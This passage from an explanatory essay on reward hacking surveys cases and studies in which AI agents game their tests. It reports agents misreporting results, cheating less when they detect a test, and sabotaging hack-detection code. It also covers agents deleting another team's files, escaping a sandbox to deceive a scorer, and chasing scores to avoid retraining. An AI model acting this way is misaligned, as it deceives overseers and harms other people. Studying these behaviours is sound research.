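*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", because a proxy fails it by misranking a single pair of policies. The paper proposes calling a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy. Hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, the corridor robots are hacking at 25 deliveries per hour but not at four. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues agree, and only experiments can show how often it does.

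### From a boat race to a chess engine

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat race. In the game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

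Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets was meant to guide the boat along the course, but it changed which policy was best. A bonus for moving forward along the course, with an equal penalty for moving back, wouldn't have changed the best policy, because the two would have cancelled out over a full circle.

The boat's agent learned only from the score and had no concept of a race. Language models can explain what racing and cheating are, but they still take similar shortcuts. In 2025, Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

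The boat's agent had learned its loop because looping repeatedly earned reward in that same game. During the chess test, o3 received no reward, only a written instruction to win. It used methods it already had, so a test like this measures habits from earlier training.

### How often do current models cheat?

In early December 2026, news stories reported that the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

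| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The request covered disk space but not other people's files, much as the delivery proxy left out the corridor.

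The rates are rough. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%, but someone whose work resembled that scenario might see a rate closer to 20%.

Cheating has not declined steadily either. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reported a record high. Very low rates were also possible before the newest models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from a file's metadata, and the lowest rate of shortcut-taking was 0%.

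Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used honeypots, tasks built around a tempting shortcut. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of these runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, although the two models tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Nearly all of Fable's cheating was in two environments, where it misreported the numbers in its own code. Its account of its work looked so honest that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had made a mistake.

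In one honeypot, peralice also added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative. If a model cheats less when there are signs that it is being tested, a low cheating rate in tests may understate how often it cheats in real use.

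Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't settle whether it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most wouldn't admit it. AISI adds that the models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either.

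### When does a shortcut count as hacking?

All these rates depend on somebody's judgement about what counts as cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, November 2026) shows how much can depend on a single word. Hoang repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra has to beat a strong chess program. According to the instructions, the test measures "your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. The machine has a chess engine on it, and nothing forbids using it.

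Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed that it had in its final answer. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what you can work out through your own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines. Astra read it at the start of each of five new games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

Five games are very few. A model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in five games out of five about once in 20 attempts. Hoang went on to try 41 shorter wordings, three times each, and tested the five most promising in ten more games:

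| Change to the instructions | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Own reasoning" instead of "ability", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Definition reads "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition reads "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition reads "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition reads "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

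Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it seemed. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so it may have misread an unstated rule rather than knowingly broken a stated one.

Brendan Long replied to Hoang that this is little help in practice. An experimenter can try dozens of wordings and see which one works, but someone using the system for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

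They are answering different questions. If reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer didn't want, then Astra hacked the original test, however it interpreted the instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether Astra knew it was doing something wrong. Its silence about the engine looks suspicious, but a model that thought the engine was allowed might not have mentioned it either. The distinction matters because a clearer instruction corrects a misreading but won't stop a model that looks for whatever the wording fails to exclude.

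To separate the two, a test has to forbid the shortcut outright. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did this with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Instructions that forbade cheating, listed banned methods and warned of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more often under some version of the warning than without one.

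About a quarter of the cheating continued despite an explicit ban, so ambiguity cannot explain that part. The rest may or may not have been an honest misunderstanding, because a model that knew all along what the tester wanted would also stop when told to.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

The omitted-features theorem predicts extremes, but most language models don't behave that way. An agent told to free up disk space could delete everything, but it usually doesn't. One explanation is that two of the theorem's assumptions are false for language models. The theorem assumes that the robot has "no inherent connection to the human's utility function" and that it keeps optimising until the proxy can go no higher. A language model starts with habits and common sense learned from a huge amount of human writing, and developers usually stop training early or penalise the model for drifting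 too far from where it began.

OpenAI suggested something like this in its 2016 article on the boat race. It proposed having the agent imitate human players, almost all of whom would try to finish the course. It also suggested that an agent could play many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, under which finishing matters because races usually have a finish. Pretraining does roughly this on a much larger scale.

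Gray Swan's lowest rates fit this explanation, because a task description can't list every file that an agent should leave alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also fits it, since it attributes better behaviour partly to a different mix of pretraining data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also changed how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

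*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether the improvement is real. It argues that the two models probably had similar training and came out less than two months apart, which left little time to correct serious failures in Sol. Gray Swan's result for the later GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence that the improvement is real, because Gray Swan is independent of OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out that the model recognised the tests.

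Common sense also has limits unrelated to testing. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a classic set of small grid problems as text so that language models could attempt them. The problems were designed to expose the faults of agents guided only by their reward, but language models, including frontier models, gamed them too.

Good habits from pretraining don't seem to fill every gap that the reward leaves. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current models oversell their work, play down problems, and say that they have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check, where a reward is least likely to penalise such behaviour.

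Reinforcement learning can also train a model to act against information it already has. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model whose program keeps running out of time writes that the tests only call the main function and check its return value. It then plans to return "success" without doing the work, and ends with "Let's hack." The model's reasoning evidently reflected the task's purpose. Rewarding such an answer in training makes the model more likely to do the same next time, and if this succeeds often enough, the model may also do it in other tasks.

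Some habits that models pick up from people are unhelpful in themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see their teammates' work and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there was no earlier work to see, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

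The effect carried over to new problems. When agents could see no teammates' work, 70% cheated if the earlier record had shown them an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if that record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid didn't train the agents between rounds, so they didn't learn this from a reward. People also copy what colleagues get away with, and models may have learned to do the same from human writing. Whatever the cause, a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

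### The same reward can teach different things

When pretrained habits and reward interact like this, we can't tell from the reward function alone what a system has learned. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a general argument for this. During training, a high reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to the action, and this can happen without the agent representing the reward, let alone wanting it.

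Suppose a counter adds a point whenever a delivery robot carries a parcel through the office door. Training might strengthen a tendency to head for that door, to bring parcels to people, or to make the counter go up. All three earn the same points as long as the people are in the office and the counter works. A robot with the first tendency would be useless if the office moved. A robot with the third might tamper with the counter, but only if it had come to think about the counter, and Turner argues that a reward for deliveries doesn't guarantee this.

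One objection is that training doesn't treat the three alike forever. If some training episodes offer a chance to raise the counter without delivering anything, a robot that takes the chance earns more reward, so training favours it. Turner's argument is therefore strongest where such chances are rare or the agent never tries them, whereas coding tasks with weak tests offer them constantly.

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a reward with no such flaws, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles as skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin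 elsewhere in some of the training levels made the failure less common, because going right no longer always earned the reward.

It can be hard to know what a language model might be learning besides the intended lesson. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

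The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context. In human writing, people who cheat without permission often do other bad things, and a model that learns to cheat may take on the rest of that character, but cheating with permission doesn't suggest such a character.

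This remedy is awkward because it doesn't stop the cheating. Developers also have to know which tasks a model can cheat on, or else permit cheating on every task. But it shows that a designer can influence what a model learns from a reward without changing the reward.

Later work found that cheating spreads in other settings too. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar effect without any reward. After training on examples of fairly harmless cheating, models also cheated on tasks where cheating meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. Ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, cheated on fewer than 10% of these tasks, though they may have detected that the tasks were tests.

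It is still unclear what a model that cheats is trying to achieve. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model with a reflex repeats behaviour that used to earn reward, even when the context shows that it no longer serves any purpose, while a model that pursues reward finds another way to get it when the old one stops working. The essay argues that most of the faults on Redwood Research's list are reflexes, because the same surface behaviour persists whatever the circumstances.

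Some of the cheating looks too flexible to be a fixed reflex. In Kouremetis's tests, models that had been told not to search the web probed the test's infrastructure instead. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. But the agents may have been pursuing success at the task they had been given rather than reward itself.

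Even clear evidence that a model pursues reward would not show why it does. One model might pursue a high score for its own sake, while another might do so only because a low score would lead developers to retrain it, which would interfere with some other goal. Better grading would improve the first model's behaviour whenever it expected to be graded, but the second would behave well only until it no longer needed the score.
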